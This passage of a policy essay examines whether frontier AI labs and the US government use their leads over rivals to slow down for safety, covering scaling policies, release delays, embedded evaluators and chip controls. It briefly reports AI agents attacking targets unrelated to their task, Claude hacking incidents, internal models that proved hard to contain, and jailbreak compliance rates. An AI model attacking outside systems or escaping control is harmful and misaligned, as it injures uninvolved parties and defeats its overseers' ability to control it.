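The week of testing is not directly comparable with GPT-4's six months, which covered many other kinds of safety work. GPT-4o was also not a large advance in ability, and outside experts had begun testing it in March. More tellingly, the company had set the launch date before it knew the test results. If the tests had found a serious danger, managers would have had to cancel a public event in the week of a rival's conference.

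In June 2024, OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature by about a month, saying that it wanted to improve the model's ability to refuse certain content and to prepare its computers for millions of users. As with GPT-4, safety and product readiness were both reasons to delay.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic tried to settle such questions in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied the development of new models to the protections around them:

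1. Anthropic sorts models into safety levels. Level 2 covered the models of the day. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could act on their own to a limited degree.
2. It tests a model for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power behind it grows fourfold, and at least every three months.
3. If a model reaches a new level before the matching protections are ready, Anthropic pauses training or delays release until they are.

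Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of the competition had an exception. If a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, seemed about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, Anthropic might loosen the restrictions after consulting governments. The policy therefore left room for an extreme version of the race argument.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a race to the top, in which competitors would adopt similar rules. OpenAI published a safety policy comparable to Anthropic's in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, but the British government had also asked the leading labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The rivals copied the form of Anthropic's promise, which required them to give up little at the time.

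Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Perrigo that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and that governments should set the thresholds. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that from the beginning the policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm existing chatbots could do.

By the end of 2024, Anthropic had not classed any Claude model as level 3, so its promise to pause even if other labs did not had not yet delayed its work. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

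## Frontier AI labs in 2025 and 2026

As models improved, OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their safety policies to address what a careful company should do when a rival is less careful.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its tests for catastrophic risks. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own precautions would achieve less. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards at "a more protective level".

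This reasoning is supported by Polborn's model, in which a careful player gains nothing if a careless one can cause the same disaster. But the clause hardly affects a company that is well ahead. If OpenAI were the first to build a model with some dangerous ability, no rival would have released anything comparable, so the full requirements would still apply.

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its protections were not ready for the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the new policy, the company's main justification was that it faced a collective action problem, because the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do and a company that slows down alone falls behind. Anthropic wrote in the policy's introduction that if only one developer paused, "the developers with the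 weakest protections would set the pace".

Anthropic kept a narrower promise. Perrigo reported in Time that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to the democratic-lead argument, applied to a single company. Unlike the old promise, which applied whether Anthropic was ahead or behind, the new one applies only when the company considers itself the leader. Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could often conclude in good faith that its lead is too small for it to slow down.

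In June, Anthropic called for a pause that several leading labs would agree to and outsiders could verify. A pause by one company would be easier to arrange, but Anthropic thought it would mostly give the lead to whichever labs kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

### Four months for Mythos

Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had the first of these models in February 2026. In April, it gave them to selected partners who worked on defending computer systems. It released them to customers generally in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks.

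Amodei wrote in October that by doing this, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

This is the best example so far of an AI company using its lead to slow down for safety. Anthropic had a model it could sell without a licence, and believed it was months ahead. It also knew much better what it was giving up than it had in 2022, when it kept the first Claude private before anyone knew how popular chatbots would be.

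The delay was meant to give the partners time to look for flaws while few others had such a capable tool, and to give Anthropic time to work on its safeguards. That October, the company said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, the defenders had a head start of about six months. Without the delay, attackers might have had access to a poorly protected Mythos for part of that time.

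It is harder to tell whether safety was the only reason. A company whose product helped criminals break into hospitals or banks would face lawsuits and lose customers, so some delay made commercial sense. Serving a large new model to the public also takes many chips, and outsiders could not see whether Anthropic had enough that spring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Amodei's examples of restraint cost the company a lot, but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

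Commercial damage is also hard to find. Anthropic's annualized sales rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026, *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, Reuters). They might have grown faster if Mythos had gone on sale in February. But because its sales grew sevenfold in seven months, Anthropic could wait more easily than most companies.

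### Delaying a release without delaying development

Suppose a lab finishes a model in February and its only rival will finish an equally good one in June. The lab has the market to itself for four months if it starts selling immediately, but it loses that commercial lead if it waits until June, when both models would go on sale together.

The lab's research lead may be intact, though. The lab has had the model since February, and if its engineers have used it to build the next one, the lab may now be five months ahead instead of four. To give up some of that lead, it would have to delay training the next model or keep this one out of its own research.

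The Mythos delay did not require Anthropic to do either. The Next Web reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software. The delay therefore protected the public from misuse of the model, but it gave Anthropic little extra time to learn how to control its successors. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead mainly to gain that time.

### Amodei and Calvin

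Amodei described the cost of the Mythos delay in an argument with Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. A draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress had leaked, and Calvin thought the company had not answered criticism of the bill. He listed nine things Anthropic had done that were hard to reconcile with its warnings. Amodei replied at length on 21 October, and Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange.

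| What Calvin objected to | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and let Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks | This was ordinary business that began before he called for a slowdown |
| It dropped its promise to pause, and added a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for models used only inside the company | The company needed flexibility |
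| It told Congress that hacking by Claude was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and drafted a bill that would override parts of state law | The company could have handled these better |

Anthropic later retracted part of what it had told Congress about the hacking.

The first answer is the weakest, because chips, computing deals and automated research help a leading lab get further ahead, and so count as pressing the advantage no matter when they began. A company that now wants to slow down can also change its ordinary business. Still, Anthropic had called for a slowdown only five weeks earlier, and contracts of that size would have been difficult to undo so quickly.

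Amodei answered with nine decisions of his own that he thought had cost the company money and made AI safer. Besides the Mythos delay, they were:

- supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53
- blocking so many biology questions that biologists joke about it and rivals use it to win customers
- publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on AI regulation
- a dispute with the US Department of War
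- supporting export controls
- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control
- publishing long reports on its models' risks
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Most of these steps lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, but few reduced its lead. California's law applies to its American rivals too. Export controls and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies are meant to keep China behind, so they help build a lead for democracies. Only the Mythos delay and the limits on biology clearly made Anthropic's products later or less useful.

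Mowshowitz thinks opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard AI safety turns out to be. He considers the company's failings fixable if safety mostly takes competent people who care about the problem, but thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if it is much harder than that.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main defence was that critics misunderstood the company's strategy. In his November essay, he explains that the race to the top means showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting market forces push rivals to copy it, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

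Amodei's best example is hiring. When someone turns down other labs and joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell those labs why. He says after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect.

The strategy works better for the company in front, because rivals and recruits pay more attention to it. Amodei admits that this creates "a real tension", since being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The strategy also makes slowing down harder. If Anthropic's influence on safety depends on its lead, giving up the lead also harms safety, and almost any decision to press on can look responsible. The comment about second place, which Calvin included in his list, is the logical conclusion of this reasoning.

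It is less clear whether rivals copy burdensome practices. OpenAI brought in outside assessors a month after Anthropic did, but the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the government and AI companies, had already called for outside evaluation. Labs can also follow each other in weakening safety measures. OpenAI's 2025 clause allows it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has weak ones, and Anthropic cited competitors' behaviour as its reason for dropping the promise to pause.

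### From the July letter to the November releases

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" that work. The employees were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

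Almost half of the letter's first signers worked at Anthropic and nearly a third at OpenAI. Senior leaders were among them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed the letter, which he thought noticeably raised humanity's chances of survival.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees publish their letter |
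| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing |
| 18 September | Reuters reports that Anthropic may release a new model to counter Astra |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR staff have started work inside the company |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November | Anthropic introduces Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
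| 30 November | Amodei proposes a law and announces a delay in training |

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in September. The first was that AI was advancing much faster than before, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

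He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought studying the models of that time would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous ones. Those models could not act independently or deceive people to any significant extent, and he compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

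The essay proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But the United States would keep its lead over China only if China also slowed down or was far enough behind, and an agreement with authoritarian states is the hardest of the three steps to arrange.

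Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, both supported the proposal. Their support did not commit either company to a date or a limit.

Six days after the essay appeared, Wang and colleagues reported for Reuters, citing three people, that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its initial public offering to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra. They did not report that Anthropic had brought a launch forward, and one of their sources said the company was still evaluating the model's safety. Anthropic declined to comment.

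The labs were under commercial pressure. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expenses company, and Anthropic's Claude Fable for about 8%. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, spending on OpenAI had overtaken spending on Anthropic for the first time in more than two and a half years. Some potential buyers of Anthropic's shares were reconsidering whether it still led the business market, though others thought its lead was safe. Investors also expected first place to keep changing hands, and a company that expects its lead to be short has more reason to use it quickly.

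By mid-November, two months of public agreement on pacing had not stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from launching a better model. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second on 17 November. Either company may still have held something back privately without others noticing, as happened with the delays of 2022.

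### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic kept its one firm promise from September. On 15 October, it announced that it had given six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on its safety decisions, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the private information and publish their conclusions.

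OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

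Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot block METR's reports. But the right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto. In a separate investigation between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

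Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a safety reason, because spreading research methods would make the race faster, but a company protecting its lead would also want to withhold the information. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

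The investigation found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

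METR also reviewed Anthropic's own report on this danger (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. By late November, Anthropic had said that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If METR was right about July, Anthropic could have known months sooner that it was entering the period when it wanted to be most careful.

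Evaluators such as METR can help in the way Fudenberg and Koh suggest. They can publish a finding that a company is speeding up, but they can't order the company to stop.

### Too dangerous to release

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

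OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

In its answer, Anthropic identifies the main weakness of delaying a release. A model used only internally can still escape control or help build a more dangerous successor. It would also give its owner an advantage that customers, rivals and governments could not see. A company that stopped selling its best models but kept using them for research would look cautious while still exploiting that advantage.

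Six days earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company was racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead.

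Anthropic was about to sell shares when the statement appeared, and its finances limited how much it could slow down. According to Fortune, the company disclosed in a securities filing on 2 November that it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Investors could see from the filing that the company needed to keep growing very fast to pay its bills. A long delay would put those payments at risk, even if Anthropic stayed ahead of every competitor.

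### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei published his second essay on pacing and announced that the company would delay pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, so this was a delay in development, unlike the Mythos delay.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the steps that Anthropic took without waiting for a law:

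| Step | What waits | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | The first training stage of the next generation | Research and work on existing models |
| Pause general releases of new frontier models | Sales to ordinary customers | Training and internal use |
| Wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier | Using that model for research on its successors | The same research with older models |
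| Move more than 100 staff to safety work | Some of their work on capabilities | The rest of the capability research |

Anthropic's pause on releases lasts until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect and block misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as a way for safety and security measures to keep up with development. Several of the most senior leaders of capability research are among those moving to safety work, and dozens of technical staff had already moved in the preceding months.

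Anthropic planned to use the extra six weeks to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the work was not far enough along by January.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic was three months ahead of OpenAI, the delay would use up almost half its lead. It would use up between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over a Chinese lab.

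The delay is small given the speed of Anthropic's research. Most of the company's work continued, and even if all of it had stopped for six weeks, METR's central estimate implies that the other 46 weeks of the year would have produced as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the company could have started training in November. A lab might improve its security while it waits for chips, just as Larkfield, the imaginary maker of surgical robots, tested its machine while it waited for motors. METR's staff inside Anthropic could check whether training could have started then, and if they confirmed it, the delay would be much better evidence of restraint.

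Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, after falling below their $83 offer price the week before. Other news may have moved the price, and the company had already received the money from its share sale. Still, the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the business much.

The essay also outlined a federal law for frontier AI companies. The law would require them to assess the risks before training or using a new model, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI, and the government could block models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities. Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

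Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the proposed law would require a much longer delay than the one Anthropic adopted for itself. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Anthropic waits 14. If a company trained a frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of its research for about 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait for 75%.

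Anthropic was prepared to wait 14 days by itself, but would wait two or three months only if its competitors had to wait too. The difference is easy to understand in a race with close rivals. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment that might grow longer.

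## What the United States has done with its AI lead

The US government can make every American AI lab wait, which no company can do to its rivals. The further behind the Chinese labs are, the longer the government could hold American labs back without the country losing its lead.

### The lead in months

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has published both an estimate and its method. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. The method has three steps:

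1. CAISI gives the models the same tests in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
2. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, much as examiners do when they compare students. A model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)), so it has an even chance when its ability equals the difficulty.
3. It looks for the American model with the closest ability. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

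On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. It should solve about 78% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 20% chance of solving.

Other estimates use different models and tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a newer Chinese model with American ones. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in the newsletter *Import AI 465* on tests of models' hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. According to Parekh's summary of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, DeepSeek researchers discussed the gap privately in October.

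| Estimate | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall and 4 in hacking |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | About 3 to 6 months |

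The choice of tests can affect the measured gap as much as the models do. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 looked only two months behind. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and could have an interest in finding a larger gap, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. DeepSeek V4 scored close to GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest (97% against 100%) but far lower on CAISI's private software test (44% against 78%).

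Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. These percentages can mislead, because two models can have close scores on a test that is easy for both even if one is much better at harder work.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in tests of building web pages. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. A government deciding whether its lead was large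 enough to allow a pause would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two tests.

A trend line smooths out such differences, but it can also hide a sudden jump. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, therefore reports both a range for the current gap and a figure from the longer trend.

All the tests in the table compare released models. American labs have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead in research may be larger than the measured one. When an American lab delays a release, the lead also looks smaller, even if the lab's research continues at full speed.

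### The lead in chips

The American lead in computing power is much larger. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, the main Chinese chip maker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls.

American labs lead by only several months, despite a 25-to-1 advantage in chip production, because Chinese labs have not depended on Huawei's chips. They have used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in foreign data centres, and trained their models on the output of American models, a technique called distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of that output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

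American companies began policing distillation much more strictly in September, and in November the Commerce Department restricted the use of foreign data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai has since missed the planned date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because distillation has become harder. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible.

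### Who owns the lead?

Suppose two American labs, Alder and Birch, are first and second in the world. Alder is two months ahead of Birch and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab. All three labs move at the same speed, and Alder wants three months for safety work.

| Who waits | Position of the two labs | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Alder is 2 months ahead | 9 months |
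| Alder, for 3 months | Birch is 1 month ahead | 7 months |
| Both, for 3 months | Alder is 2 months ahead | 6 months |
| Both, for 8 months | Alder is 2 months ahead | 1 month |

The United States could wait more than eight months and still be ahead of China, but Alder can't wait more than two without losing first place to Birch. Waiting also does little for safety if Birch doesn't wait too. Birch would reach the same level of capability two months after Alder would have, so Alder can delay the most advanced AI by two months at most, however long it stops.

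A longer delay requires Birch to stop too. The labs could try to agree on one, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products may break antitrust law, and a third lab could ignore it. The labs can therefore use the national margin only if the government sets or at least approves a common limit. A larger lead over China does not solve this problem, because Alder would still be only two months ahead of Birch even if the Chinese lab fell two years behind.

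### What Washington did

The government has made many decisions that affect the lead since 2022, but none of them has required American labs to slow down.

| Date | Decision | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Building the lead |
| October 2023 | President Joe Biden orders developers of the largest models to report their safety tests | Safety |
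| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Pressing the advantage |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Pressing the advantage |
| August 2025 | Trump lets Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China in return for 15% of the revenue | Revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25% | Revenue |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic over its limits on military use | Power |
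| September 2026 | The United States and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | Safety |
| September 2026 | AI companies sign the White House Accord | Safety |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad | Building the lead |

The Biden administration openly wanted to get further ahead. Shortly before the first chip controls, its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Biden's executive order on AI a year later asked companies for information that could have helped the government decide when to intervene, but it did not require them to get permission before releasing a model.

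Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Days later, he told officials to change policies that might hold AI back (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Lawfare, 2026). The title of his AI Action Plan began with "Winning the Race", and the plan's main goal was "dominance in this global race". The plan did include research on making AI more reliable and easier to understand. It also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese models, so the government was at least trying to find out how far ahead the country was.

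The chip sales are the clearest case of Washington risking part of its lead, and it did so for money and market share. The government blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer. One executive at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge", according to Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, defended the sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology and deny Huawei customers. If he was right, giving up some of the lead at first would have protected it later. But Beijing pressed companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, and Nvidia stopped selling to China altogether in November 2026.

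The dispute with Anthropic began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

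The government had a respectable argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Even so, the Pentagon could have bought from another company without punishing Anthropic. According to Arbel and Tokson, Hegseth had also argued that moving too slowly was a greater danger than using imperfectly aligned AI. The lesson for a leading lab was that it could lose much more than the contract in question by setting a safety limit.

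The White House Accord of 29 September was a partial move in the other direction. It set out voluntary safety commitments, and on 3 December the White House set deadlines for them. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

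Because the leading American labs make the same commitments, none of them has to fear falling behind its domestic rivals by being careful. This is the kind of coordination that Alder and Birch need. But the companies have agreed only to spend money and allow inspections. They can meet both deadlines without delaying any model, so the Accord has not used any of the national lead. It could help the government use that lead later, because auditors who already work with every lab could check whether each one was obeying a speed limit.

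### The incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for the American and Chinese governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

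Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the proposal before the summit (TechSpot, *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents*, 2026). At a meeting in New York, economic officials had discussed early warnings of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and neither government promised to limit its AI development.

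Anthropic argues that talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". A rival that is far behind has more to gain from a deal, and the leader has more to offer and can make concessions at less risk.

The incident channel does not fit this argument well. The governments agreed to it two months after Kimi K3 appeared, when the measured American lead was close to its smallest since 2023. Evidently they did not need a large American lead to make an agreement that requires little of either side and helps both. Fear may have mattered more. The agreement came soon after OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, just as the original nuclear hotline of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis. But the leaders did not sound equally worried. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI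 could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must remain under human control.

Agreements that require a real sacrifice might still depend on one country having a lead, but the Cold War evidence for this is mixed. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb when the Baruch Plan failed, and it got a limit on missile launchers in 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken it in land-based missiles. But the large withdrawals of nuclear weapons in 1991 came when the Soviet Union was collapsing. A lead also gives the country that is behind a reason to catch up before it accepts any limits. The United States gave China another reason when it introduced new chip restrictions seven weeks after the summit.

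### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Many American politicians think slowing down for safety could let China take the lead. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the country paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz has argued that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Sacks said in 2025 that China might be only three to six months behind. In December 2026, Axios reported that he called Amodei's plan for pacing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company has shaped to suit itself.

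Losing the lead could also make AI less safe, because Chinese labs seem to take fewer precautions. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025, and that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused to build a working attack in CAISI's tests.

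This is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but much weaker against a pause that is short compared with the lead. Politicians rarely make that distinction. They used the same argument against state AI laws and safety reporting, which would have delayed development by days or not at all.

Slowing down may also give up less of the American lead than it seems, because Chinese labs learn from the models that American labs release. Arbel and Tokson point to OpenAI's o1, the first model to reason at length before answering. Its release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. If OpenAI had kept o1 private for three more months, DeepSeek's model might have come later too. The chip restrictions would also reduce the loss. If they halved the speed of Chinese progress, Chinese labs could make up only about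 six weeks during a three-month American pause.

### The objection to calling it a race

Arbel and Tokson think it is a mistake to call AI competition a race, because it has no finish line and rivals soon copy the leading country's methods. They accept that a lead is worth having, but object that politicians treat it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis they would apply to drugs, cars or power plants.

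They also argue that talk of a race can create one. When one government speeds up to protect itself, the other sees a threat and speeds up too, which seems to prove the first was right. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, and thinks claims of such a race have made regulation and cooperation harder. Belfield draws a similar warning from the missile gap.

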